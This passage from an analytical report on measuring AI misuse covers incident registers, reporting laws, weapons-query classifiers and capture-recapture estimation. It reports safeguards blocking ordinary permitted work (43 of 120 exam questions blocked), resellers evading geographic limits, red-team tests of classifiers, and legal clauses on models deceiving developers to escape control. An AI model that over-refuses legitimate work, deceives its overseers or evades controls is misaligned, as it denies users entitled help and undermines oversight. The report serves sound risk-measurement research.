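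Developers' own cases suggest that the uplift from AI varies widely. OpenAI found that social media posts from the same AI-generated batch got between almost no views and tens of thousands, and that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. In the Cambodian scam, targeted advertising seems to have brought in many victims. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. In hacking, by contrast, Anthropic says that individuals and small groups sustained attacks on many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. These are the companies' judgements about what would have happened without AI, and no outside group has a record of the same attackers working without it.

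Both companies could be right, since copying and translating messages was already easy without AI, while skilled hacking was not. If so, an analyst can't estimate how many incidents AI caused by removing one fixed share of the incidents that involved it. The right share may also change with severity. Fraud was common long before AI, so much of the harm from AI-assisted fraud would have happened anyway. But if an amateur could not have made a weapon without a model's help, all of the harm from that weapon is due to AI. Removing the same share of incidents at every level of severity could therefore underestimate AI's contribution to the most severe harm.

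Forecasting how often AI-assisted catastrophes will happen requires λ₁, but someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs λ₁ − λ₀ and also has to consider whether blocked users would switch to another model.

### What mandatory reporting will add

Three sets of rules require, or will require, developers to report some incidents to the authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The term covers harm large enough to count as catastrophic under the law. It also covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if either leads to injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text largely follows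 California's, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. It sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

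These reports should be more complete than news stories, and will come from companies that can see how their models were used. But there may be very few. In the invented register, a rule with only California's $1 billion threshold would produce one report a decade. It would not cover most of the 1,000 smaller incidents a year that an analyst needs to fit a curve.

The rules are also poorly designed for collecting precursors. Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international attention and tried them on ten cases. They found that laws that apply only once harm is confirmed miss incidents where the developer sees only the start. A company may discover that its model helped someone with a weapon, or that a thief copied its weights, and never learn what happened next. The police or doctors who see the harm may not know that a model was involved.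 They also found that SB 53 and the AI Act require harm in most cases. The one clear exception they identified is California's rule on deceptive models, which does not concern human misuse.

In one of the ten cases, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found 1.5 million access tokens. The actual harm was limited, but a criminal who found the tokens first could have done far more. Only the near-miss criterion captured this danger, and no binding AI rules require companies to report near misses. Ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often this happens, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The lack of a reporting requirement, however, is clear from the text of the rules alone.

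Public health rules avoid this problem by making some events reportable whatever their outcome. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same for theft of model weights, loss of control, and AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They would also group small incidents that share a cause, as EU rules already require banks to do for computer failures. These reports would give analysts a count of serious precursors, which they could then score as the NRC does.

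### How the records fit the five assumptions

The estimate of 0.01 a year from the invented register depended on five assumptions, and no available source satisfies all of them. The FBI comes closest to satisfying the first, because it records most losses in dollars. No source yet has enough large, comparable losses to test the shape of the tail.

| Source | One scale of harm | Complete, or evenly incomplete | One population of actors | One tail shape | Stationary process |
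|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, MIT tracker and OECD monitor | No: money, injury and distress are mixed, though MIT rates severity | No: depends on press coverage, and on submissions for the first two | No: includes accidents as well as many kinds of misuse | Untestable without comparable loss figures | Doubtful: AI changes, and so do the database's entry rules |
| Anthropic | No: counts stolen records and breached organisations | No: favours notable and novel cases | No: spies, criminals, activists and spyware firms | Untestable: selection bends the curve | Doubtful: models and safeguards change |
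| OpenAI | No: scammers' claimed takings, or the spread of posts | No: the company chooses the cases | No: scammers and state-linked groups | Untestable: too few measured losses | Doubtful: topics change between reports |
| FBI | Mostly: dollars, but with much hacking damage left out | No: victims must notice AI and file a complaint | Closer: mainly fraudsters | Untestable from totals alone | Unknown: one year of AI data |
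| Reports under the new laws | No: separate tests for deaths, injuries and property | Possibly, above the legal thresholds | No: covers misuse and loss of control | Untestable: very few events expected | Unknown: reporting has only begun |

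## What do refused or flagged weapons queries show?

AI developers can also count how often people ask their models for help with weapons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to build biological weapons or make poisons since the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026). Neither source establishes whether any of these users meant to attack anyone.

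Automated systems produce much larger counts. A *classifier* is a small AI model that reads users' messages or a larger model's replies and scores how likely they are to break a rule. If the score passes a cutoff, the classifier *flags* the text. Depending on the system, a flag may lead to a refusal, a switch to a weaker model, a review by staff or a second automated check.

### Who asks about weapons?

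The same flagged question could come from any of four groups of people. Some are curious, such as students and novelists. Some are scientists whose legitimate work involves pathogens or toxins. Others are testing the safeguards, often because the developer pays them to. A few may intend harm.

The most informative breakdown so far comes from a mistake at Anthropic. For eleven months, until April 2026, the company's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models to help improve them. About 50,000 people produced 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later used a model to search those exchanges for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts.

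| Source of the transcript | Flagged | Per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 632 |
| Deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 | 316 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 52 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last row and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially *dual-use* (the same knowledge could help or harm people). They read only 30 of the 378 test transcripts. By the rule of three, finding no problems in 30 still allows for problems in up to about 10% of the 378. The unread transcripts matter because Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have got a job as a tester at one of its vendors. Testers are also much more common among contractors than among the public, so these proportions do not apply to ordinary users.

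### Why almost all flags are false alarms

Suppose a developer's models handle 100 million conversations a year, 10 of which involve real intent to cause mass harm. A classifier flags 95% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These figures are invented.

True flags: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False flags: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

The classifier wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, but harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones ten million to one, so only about one flag in 10,500 is real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million.

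Changes in the total are no more informative. If the number of conversations with real intent doubled to 20, the expected number of flags would rise by 9.5, while random variation alone would typically move a count of 100,000 by about 300 in either direction.

The classifier may still be a good safeguard, since it stops nine or ten dangerous conversations while annoying some harmless users. It also leaves investigators far fewer conversations to search. But the number of flagged conversations depends almost entirely on how often the classifier flags harmless ones by mistake.

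### What developers have published

Anthropic's classifiers for its main models have the best-documented refusal and flag rates. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of real user traffic and its replacement refused 0.05%. The newer system has two stages. The first flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, and passes them to a more accurate classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can have more false positives because its flags do not cause refusals.

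| What the analyst counts | Published rate | Number per 100 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage flags, newer system | 5.5% | 5.5 million |
| Refusals, 2025 system | 0.38% | 380,000 |
| Refusals, newer system | 0.05% | 50,000 |

The same traffic through the newer system could therefore yield either 5.5 million suspicious exchanges or 50,000.

United Nations University calls the 0.05% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of all traffic that the system refused, rightly or wrongly. The two would be nearly equal if almost every refused exchange were harmless. Developers also use "false positive" more narrowly. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it means a flag on content outside the topics the classifier is supposed to cover. A novelist's request for a working nerve agent recipe is within those topics, so the developer counts the flag as correct,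 while an analyst counting would-be attackers would consider it a false alarm. A classifier that made no mistakes by the developer's standard could still flag mostly people who intend no harm.

The share of dangerous conversations that a classifier catches is harder to measure. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer system, but their success rate may differ from that of real attackers, and nobody knows how many real attackers went unnoticed. In the example, the 95% is harder to know than any other figure except the number of people with real intent.

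### Why the counts change

Developers can change the number of flagged queries without any change in what users want. Lowering the cutoff for a flag produces more of them, and rewriting the rules can have an even larger effect. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model, because it judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on narrower rules, and the number of diverted biology questions fell by about 85% in its tests. An analyst who saw only the totals might conclude that interest in biological weapons had fallen sharply.

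The number of blocked queries also depends on the model. In a small test from June 2026, a pseudonymous tester, seconds0, gave the same 120 ordinary exam questions to Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered every question. Counts can also drop to zero because flags aren't being recorded. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, the setting that turned off blocking also turned off flag logging.

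Totals also depend on whether the analyst counts queries, accounts or people. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a safety document from July 2025, describes a monitor that checks user messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers, so one conversation can set off several flags. One person can have many accounts, and OpenAI has measures to catch banned users who return under new ones. An account can also have many users. Anthropic found that one belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

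Bans don't measure the number of people involved either. Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, and its July 2026 update gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and resellers create thousands of accounts to get around that rule, so the eightfold rise doesn't show that there were eight times as many dangerous users.

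Grouping flags by user helps remove random errors. If two million harmless users each had 50 conversations a year, and each conversation had an independent 0.1% chance of a flag, only about 40 of those users would collect three or more flags in a year. In practice the errors are not independent, because a virologist may set off the classifier every working day. Requiring repeated flags therefore screens out most curious people but leaves the scientists and the testers.

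### Anthropic's five biological cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, which the previous section used for cyber operations, also describes five investigations of biological research. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Subject | What Anthropic observed | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A grant application for work at a military institute, sent through a platform that served dozens of scientists | Blocked the requests |
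| Bird flu | A researcher who planned experiments with Claude over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A grant application that a reseller's customer drafted with Claude in about an hour | Did not block it |
| Venoms | A state-supported project with painkillers and other medicines as its stated goal | Let most of it through |
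| Toxins | Work for a national programme, in which the researcher asked Claude to keep progress reports vague | Let most of it through |

Anthropic does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm. All five projects were dual-use, because research into how a virus causes disease can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus. The company could read the conversations but could not see what happened in the laboratories. The users' secrecy was also ambiguous, since anyone in an unsupported country has to disguise their location to use Claude. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points out that most researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed their work was basic or defensive science.

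Anthropic did not need to establish the users' intent to ban them. The users had got around its geographic restrictions, which it could tell from how they connected, and it gives this as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases. It also chose to be overly cautious because the possible consequences were so severe, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. An analyst should therefore not record the five cases in a register as five attempted attacks. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's judgement of the cases, as one critic objected in Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*.

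A count of refusals would have missed at least three of the five. The classifier was mainly meant to keep novices from making known weapons, but these users were professionals, and some were working on new compounds. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### What is a refused query a precursor of?

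OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. People can ask about any stage without doing any physical work, so a question about release does not mean that the person has acquired anything. A refused query is normally at most a precursor to an attempt, and only if the person is serious.

There is still a reasonable case for using such queries. Someone planning an attack has to learn how to do it, and may ask a model before buying anything that would alert the police. OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to question a model persistently, for weeks or months, to succeed with its help, so a serious attempt might leave a long record of queries. OpenAI also separates dual-use biology from requests for help that has almost no legitimate use, and those requests should be a better sign of intent than biology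 flags in general.

The most capable attackers may never have a query refused or flagged, because they may already have the expertise, use another model or disguise each request as ordinary science. Anthropic considers open talk of causing harm a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. If so, the queries easiest to recognise as malicious come disproportionately from people unlikely to succeed, and a rise in them could leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.

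Scoring flags like reactor precursors exposes a further problem. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the truly dangerous conversations in the example would have led to a catastrophe (another invented figure). The yearly rate is then 9.5 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.001, which is roughly 1 in 105 million for each of the 100,000 flags. If the developer then lowered its cutoff and the flags doubled, an analyst who kept using the same score would double the estimated risk, although no user had changed their behaviour. The number of flags adds no information about the risk, because the original estimate comes entirely from two guesses: how many people are serious, and how likely they are to succeed.

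Anthropic's own estimates of success are very uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviews the company's figures for well-resourced groups that might develop new biological weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. Mowshowitz argues that several of these figures are too low, partly because Anthropic thinks some attempts are probably under way. The calculation also assumes a known group with the means to build a weapon, so estimating the risk from an unknown flagged user would require multiplying by the chance that the user belongs to such a group.

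### Follow-up data that would make the counts usable

The most useful addition would be the number of investigated and confirmed cases per 1,000 flags. Anthropic has come closest to this for hacking. Its Frontier Red Team studied 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, with a summary of the activity on each. Even there, the starting point was banned accounts rather than all flags. For weapons queries, developers would need to publish:

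- how many flags staff investigated, how they chose them, and how many they confirmed as attempts to cause harm, with the evidence required for confirmation;
- how many came from testers, scientists and curious users;
- how many separate people were behind the flags, as far as the developer can tell;
- when the model, cutoff or rules changed, and how many flags the old and new versions produce on the same conversations;
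- what investigators found in a sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag.

A random sample of flags would have to be very large. Investigators who checked 1,000 random flags from the invented example would have only a 9% chance of finding a real case. If they found none, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 3 per 1,000, or 300 in the full 100,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 investigations without a confirmed case. Checking a larger share of the users with repeated or especially serious flags would be more efficient, and publishing the sampling rates would let analysts adjust for the uneven sampling.

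Confirmation also requires evidence from outside the chat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* states that the company may investigate users further and notify the police in egregious cases. The number of these referrals, and what the police found, would help show how often people who asked about a weapon had also tried to obtain materials for one.

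## How much AI misuse is never recorded?

Every record of AI misuse misses some incidents. The *dark figure* is the number of incidents that nobody recorded. It distorts an estimate most when the missing share varies with the size of the harm, because this makes the slope of the exceedance curve wrong, and the resulting error grows as the curve is extended further beyond the data.

### Why misuse goes unrecorded

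Some victims do not know they were attacked, because a spy can copy a company's files without anyone noticing. Others do not realise that AI was involved, which the FBI suspects is true of many fraud victims. Still others know what happened but do not report it because they are embarrassed or see no chance of getting their money back.

Companies may keep quiet about misuse to avoid lawsuits or losing customers. In 2023 the AI Incident Database began tagging public responses from the organisations that built or used the AI system in each incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of new incidents since then have such a response. Those incidents were already public, so companies are probably even less likely to disclose ones that nobody has heard of.

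Some misuse also involves models that nobody monitors. A developer can search the conversations on its own servers, but it can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority intervened. No regulator counts how often people use those copies.

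### Estimating the total from two lists

A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and later catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the tagged fish should be about a fifth of all the fish in the lake. This method is called *capture-recapture*. Its basic formula is named after C. G. J. Petersen, who studied plaice in a Danish fjord in the 1890s, and Frederick Lincoln, who used leg bands to estimate waterfowl numbers in 1930. Researchers have since used the method to estimate the number of undiscovered faults in large computer programs, according to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018).

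For incidents, two lists take the place of the two catches. If the lists hold n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, then

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose one database holds 200 incidents of AI misuse from a given year, another holds 150, and 30 are in both. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000. The databases contain 200 + 150 − 30 = 320 different incidents, so the dark figure, the number of incidents in neither database, is an estimated 680.

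This formula tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. The usual remedy is Chapman's correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end: (201 × 151 ÷ 31) − 1 ≈ 978. The 95% interval runs from about 700 to 1,260 and accounts only for chance variation in which incidents appear on each list.

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses a similar problem, using several reporting systems to estimate both the number of unreported incidents and the deaths in them.

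### Do lists of AI incidents meet the assumptions?

The formula assumes a *closed population*, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of incidents. The FBI's complaints come mainly from Americans, while the AI Incident Database covers the whole world. If the second list covers only the United States and 100 of the 200 incidents on the first list happened elsewhere, the correct calculation for the United States is 100 × 150 ÷ 30 = 500. The lists must also cover the same period. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of self-driving car incidents reached the AI Incident Database an average of 170 days after the event, so an analyst who compares lists too early will miss some of the overlap.

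The analyst must also match incidents correctly. Missing 10 of the 30 shared incidents would raise the estimate from 1,000 to 1,500, and wrongly matching 10 more would lower it to 750. An analyst outside Anthropic and the FBI often could not match their records at all, because Anthropic withholds many victims' names and the FBI publishes totals instead of individual complaints. Paeth and colleagues add that news reports often group similar accidents together without enough detail to tell them apart, and that long-running disinformation campaigns have no clear boundaries.

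The estimate also assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list. This is clearly false for AI incidents. Richards and colleagues found that the number of news reports behind an entry in the AI Incident Database ranged from 1 to 58. Famous cases are likely to be on both lists and obscure ones on neither, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) gives an example in which two lists together catch 20% of cases and some cases are much easier to catch than others. The estimated total is only five-ninths of the true one.

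Finally, the lists must be independent, so that being on one does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. But the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and AIAAIC all draw on similar public reports. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 250. One database includes 80% of the covered incidents, or 200, and another includes 60%, or 150. If inclusion in one database doesn't affect a covered incident's chance of inclusion in the other, 250 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 120 incidents appear in both. The formula then gives a total of 200 × 150 ÷ 120 = 250, the number the press covered. Since the two databases together contain 230 incidents, the formula puts the dark figure at 20, when the true number is 770.

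The databases can also influence the press. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later the Guardian ran a story about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

Using very different sources can cause the opposite error. Imagine 500 frauds and 500 hacks. A police list includes 36% of the frauds and 4% of the hacks, while a developer's list includes 3% of the frauds and 27% of the hacks. The lists again hold 200 and 150 incidents, but they share only about 11, so the estimate is roughly 2,800 instead of 1,000. Estimating fraud and hacking separately would solve this problem if the lists shared enough incidents of each kind.

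### Adding a third list

A third list lets the analyst measure some of the dependence between lists. In the news example, suppose the police also receive complaints about 20% of all incidents, whether or not the press covers them. The expected counts are as follows.

| Where the incident appears (invented) | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Both databases and the police list | 24 |
| Both databases only | 96 |
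| Database A and the police list only | 16 |
| Database B and the police list only | 6 |
| Database A only | 64 |
| Database B only | 24 |
| Police list only | 154 |
| Nowhere | Unknown |

The standard tool for such data is a *log-linear model*. It writes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of a constant, a term for each list the incident is on and a term for each pair of those lists. The pair terms capture dependence, such as two databases using the same stories. An incident on no list has only the constant, μ, so the dark figure is e^μ. With three lists there are seven counts and seven terms to estimate, and the solution is

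dark figure = (24 × 64 × 24 × 154) ÷ (96 × 16 × 6) = 616

Adding the 384 recorded incidents gives the correct total of 1,000, whereas the two databases alone gave 250.

The calculation leaves out a term for all three lists together, because seven counts are too few to determine eight terms. It therefore assumes that the link between the two databases is equally strong among incidents the police know about and incidents they don't. Binette and Steorts stress that an assumption of this kind cannot be tested with the data. The assumption fails if, for example, news coverage encourages victims to complain. Suppose the police still have 200 complaints, but 100 are about the 250 incidents in the news and 100 are about the other 750. The same formula then gives a dark figure of 162 instead of 662, and a total of 500 instead of 1,000.

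Adding more lists may not remove the error. In another of Binette and Steorts's examples, about three-quarters of cases appear on no list, and some cases are moderately more likely to be recorded than others. The estimate is about half the true total with any number of lists from three to six.

### The UK modern slavery estimate

The British government used this method, also known as *multiple systems estimation*, to estimate how many people in the UK were victims of modern slavery in 2013. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) describes the calculation. Silverman started with six lists, from sources including police forces, local authorities, charities and the general public, which contained 2,744 potential victims. From these he estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000, and the government published the estimate as part of the strategy that led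 to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

After the National Crime Agency's list was merged with that of the police forces, only 221 people, or 8.1%, were on more than one list. Silverman later found that another established method gave a central estimate of 23,000 from the merged data, but 11,400 when he left out the list from the general public. Reports on that list sometimes lacked the detail needed to match them reliably with other records. Estimates from Dutch data were even less stable, with the figure from his original method rising from about 60,000 to 146,000 when the two smallest of six lists were merged. He developed a new method, which gave about 12,300 for the UK, close to his original figure.

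Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019) criticised the UK estimate in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Supporters of the method replied in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020), and the critics responded (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2020). The two sides disagreed about the method's assumptions and about how stable and accurate its results were. Binette and Steorts note that epidemiologists had almost the same argument around 1999, and that the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up a similar method in the 1820s after a colleague questioned its assumptions.

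Binette and Steorts also found a way to test the method without knowing the true number of victims. British local authorities had recorded 94 people, of whom 40 were also on other lists. The researchers treated the 94 as the whole population and tried to estimate that number using only the other lists' records of the 40. They repeated this with other lists and countries. On average, the four methods they tried gave estimates 16% to 41% too low, and the best method's 95% intervals contained the true number about 90% of the time. These results are encouraging, but everyone in the test was on at least one list, so the test doesn't measure how well the methods count people whom no organisation would ever find.

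Lists of AI misuse would be harder to use. The British agencies at least had records of individual people to compare.

### A comparison with compulsory reports

Self-driving cars provide a check on how well news-based records reflect events. Companies testing them on California's roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state received reports of as many as 22 collisions a month.

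The researchers used each source separately to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated". The two sets of assignments matched for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. Delays in news coverage did not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation.

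Some of the disagreement arises because the database recorded no incidents in 54% of months, while the state received at least one collision report every month. The two could therefore have agreed in at most 46% of months. In the 39 months when the database recorded incidents, the phases matched in about 13, compared with roughly 8 expected by chance. The paper gives the total as 85 months, although its dates span only 74. The database figures it used also seem to include some crashes outside California and some Teslas with human drivers, so the two sources may not have covered the same cars.

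The study compares timing and does not estimate how many collisions the database missed. Even so, its findings are a reason not to use trends in news-based records to measure misuse. A crash on a public road is hard to hide and the company operating the car is easy to identify, whereas most AI-assisted fraud and hacking is easier to hide and harder to trace.

### How uneven detection tilts the curve

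Abraham and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database contains too few minor events relative to high-profile ones. An exceedance curve based on such records is flatter than the true curve. The next table applies invented detection rates to the invented register. The rates rise from 10% for all incidents of at least $100,000 to 100% for those of at least $100 million.

| Harm of at least | Recorded incidents | Share recorded | Corrected number |
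|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| $1 million | 100 | 22% | 464 |
| $10 million | 10 | 46% | 22 |
| $100 million | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The corrected count falls by a factor of 10,000 over three tenfold steps in harm, so α = 4 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.33 instead of 1. Extending the corrected line to $10 billion gives

1 × 100^(−1.33) ≈ 0.002 events a year,

or about one every 460 years. The original estimate was one a century. The correction adds 9,000 incidents a year but makes the estimated rate of catastrophes almost five times lower, because all the missing incidents are small ones.

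This result depends on the true curve being a straight line. In this example the register includes every incident above $100 million, so the recorded and true curves are the same there. If the true curve is straight, the recorded curve must become steeper at $100 million, because detection can't rise any further. If the recorded curve instead continues with α = 1, the original 0.01 is right and the true curve bends. One incident above $100 million is not enough to tell which is true.

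Detection could also get worse as harm increases. A large theft of secrets may stay hidden, and people investigating a huge loss may miss AI's part in it. If the register held half of incidents of at least $100,000 but only a tenth of those of at least $100 million, the true numbers would be 2,000 and 10. A line through those points has α ≈ 0.77 and gives about 0.3 incidents a year of at least $10 billion, 30 times the original estimate.

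In principle, an analyst could measure detection by using capture-recapture separately in each size range. There may be enough small incidents for this, but the top range has only one, which is too few to estimate what share is missing. One missed incident of at least $100 million would lower the corrected α from 1.33 to 1.23 and roughly triple the estimated rate at $10 billion, to about 0.007 a year.

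## Can fraud losses, cyber damage and deaths share one scale?

The invented register measures every harm in dollars, but AI misuse causes several kinds of harm. A voice-cloning scam steals money, an attack on a hospital's computers can cause financial losses and deaths, and an attack with a pathogen would mainly kill people. An analyst can put a dollar value on every harm, sort the harms into levels of severity, or draw a separate curve for each kind.

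### Converting deaths into money

Government economists already compare deaths with dollars when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), which reflects how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $141 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $14.1 million.

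That is the central value for 2026 at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), according to Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. The department's low and high values are $6.6 million and $21.5 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for 2025. In *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), values a fatal injury much lower, at £2.26 million, or about $2.9 million at $1.30 to the pound.

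Converting a register of incidents takes four steps.

1. Choose one year's prices and one VSL for the whole register. The Department of Transportation's value rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025, so an analyst who used each year's own value would see harm grow by more than half even if the number of deaths stayed the same.
2. Multiply the deaths in each incident by the VSL, and the injuries by smaller values. HSE uses £45,600 for an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week.
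3. Add the incident's financial losses without counting any of them twice. HSE's figure for a death already includes £570,000 of financial costs, such as lost output.
4. Count the incidents that reach each dollar threshold.

In a hypothetical case, a hacker shuts down a hospital's computers, which costs $5 million and leads to one death. The total is $19.1 million with HHS's central value for a death and $11.6 million with its low value, so the incident counts toward the $10 million row of the register. HSE's value gives a total of only $7.9 million, which is too low for that row.

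Economists designed these values for small changes in risk, such as from a safer road junction. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, warns that its equivalent figure is not the value of a life and is not meant for emergencies or rescues. Multiplying the figure by thousands of deaths assumes that the thousandth death in a disaster adds as much harm as the first.

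Official values are also open to political dispute. In February, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance on the value of a statistical life (VSL), saying that the evidence was flawed and that the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to justify regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at about $11.7 million for decades. In January 2026 it stopped doing so for two major air pollutants, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026).

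### California's two thresholds

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in either case from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the two thresholds are equally bad, one death or serious injury is equivalent to $20 million in property damage or loss ($1 billion ÷ 50).

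The threshold's wording is a poor basis for treating $20 million as the price of a death. Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths passes. Casualties and property damage aren't added together, so an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property doesn't pass, although at $20 million a death it would total $1.7 billion. An earlier draft, described in a California State Assembly analysis, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people and the damage threshold at the same $1 billion. Legislators probably weren't trying to set a price, since they halved the number of victims and kept the $1 billion, which doubled the implied price of a death from $10 million to $20 million.

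The invented register's forecast uses $10 billion as its level of harm, and the number of deaths equal to that amount depends heavily on the price assigned to each death.

| Source of the price | Price per death | Deaths equal to $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| HHS, high value | $21.5 million | 465 |
| SB 53, if its thresholds are equivalent | $20 million | 500 |
| HHS, central value | $14.1 million | 709 |
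| Earlier draft of SB 53, read the same way | $10 million | 1,000 |
| HHS, low value | $6.6 million | 1,515 |
| HSE | About $2.9 million | About 3,400 |

The register's forecast of 0.01 events a year could therefore refer to attacks that kill at least 465 people or to attacks that kill at least 3,400. The register contains only dollar losses, so it provides no evidence for either threshold.

SB 53 also excludes some misuse that meets its thresholds. To qualify, an incident must involve a model that gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as theft. A $2 billion fraud in which criminals directed the model at every step would not qualify. An analyst who uses only the $1 billion threshold will therefore count kinds of events that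 the law excludes.

### Sorting harms into levels

A severity scale avoids putting a price on a death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses its *Harm Taxonomy* to rate incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. The categories come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and the tracker adds measurable criteria for the levels.

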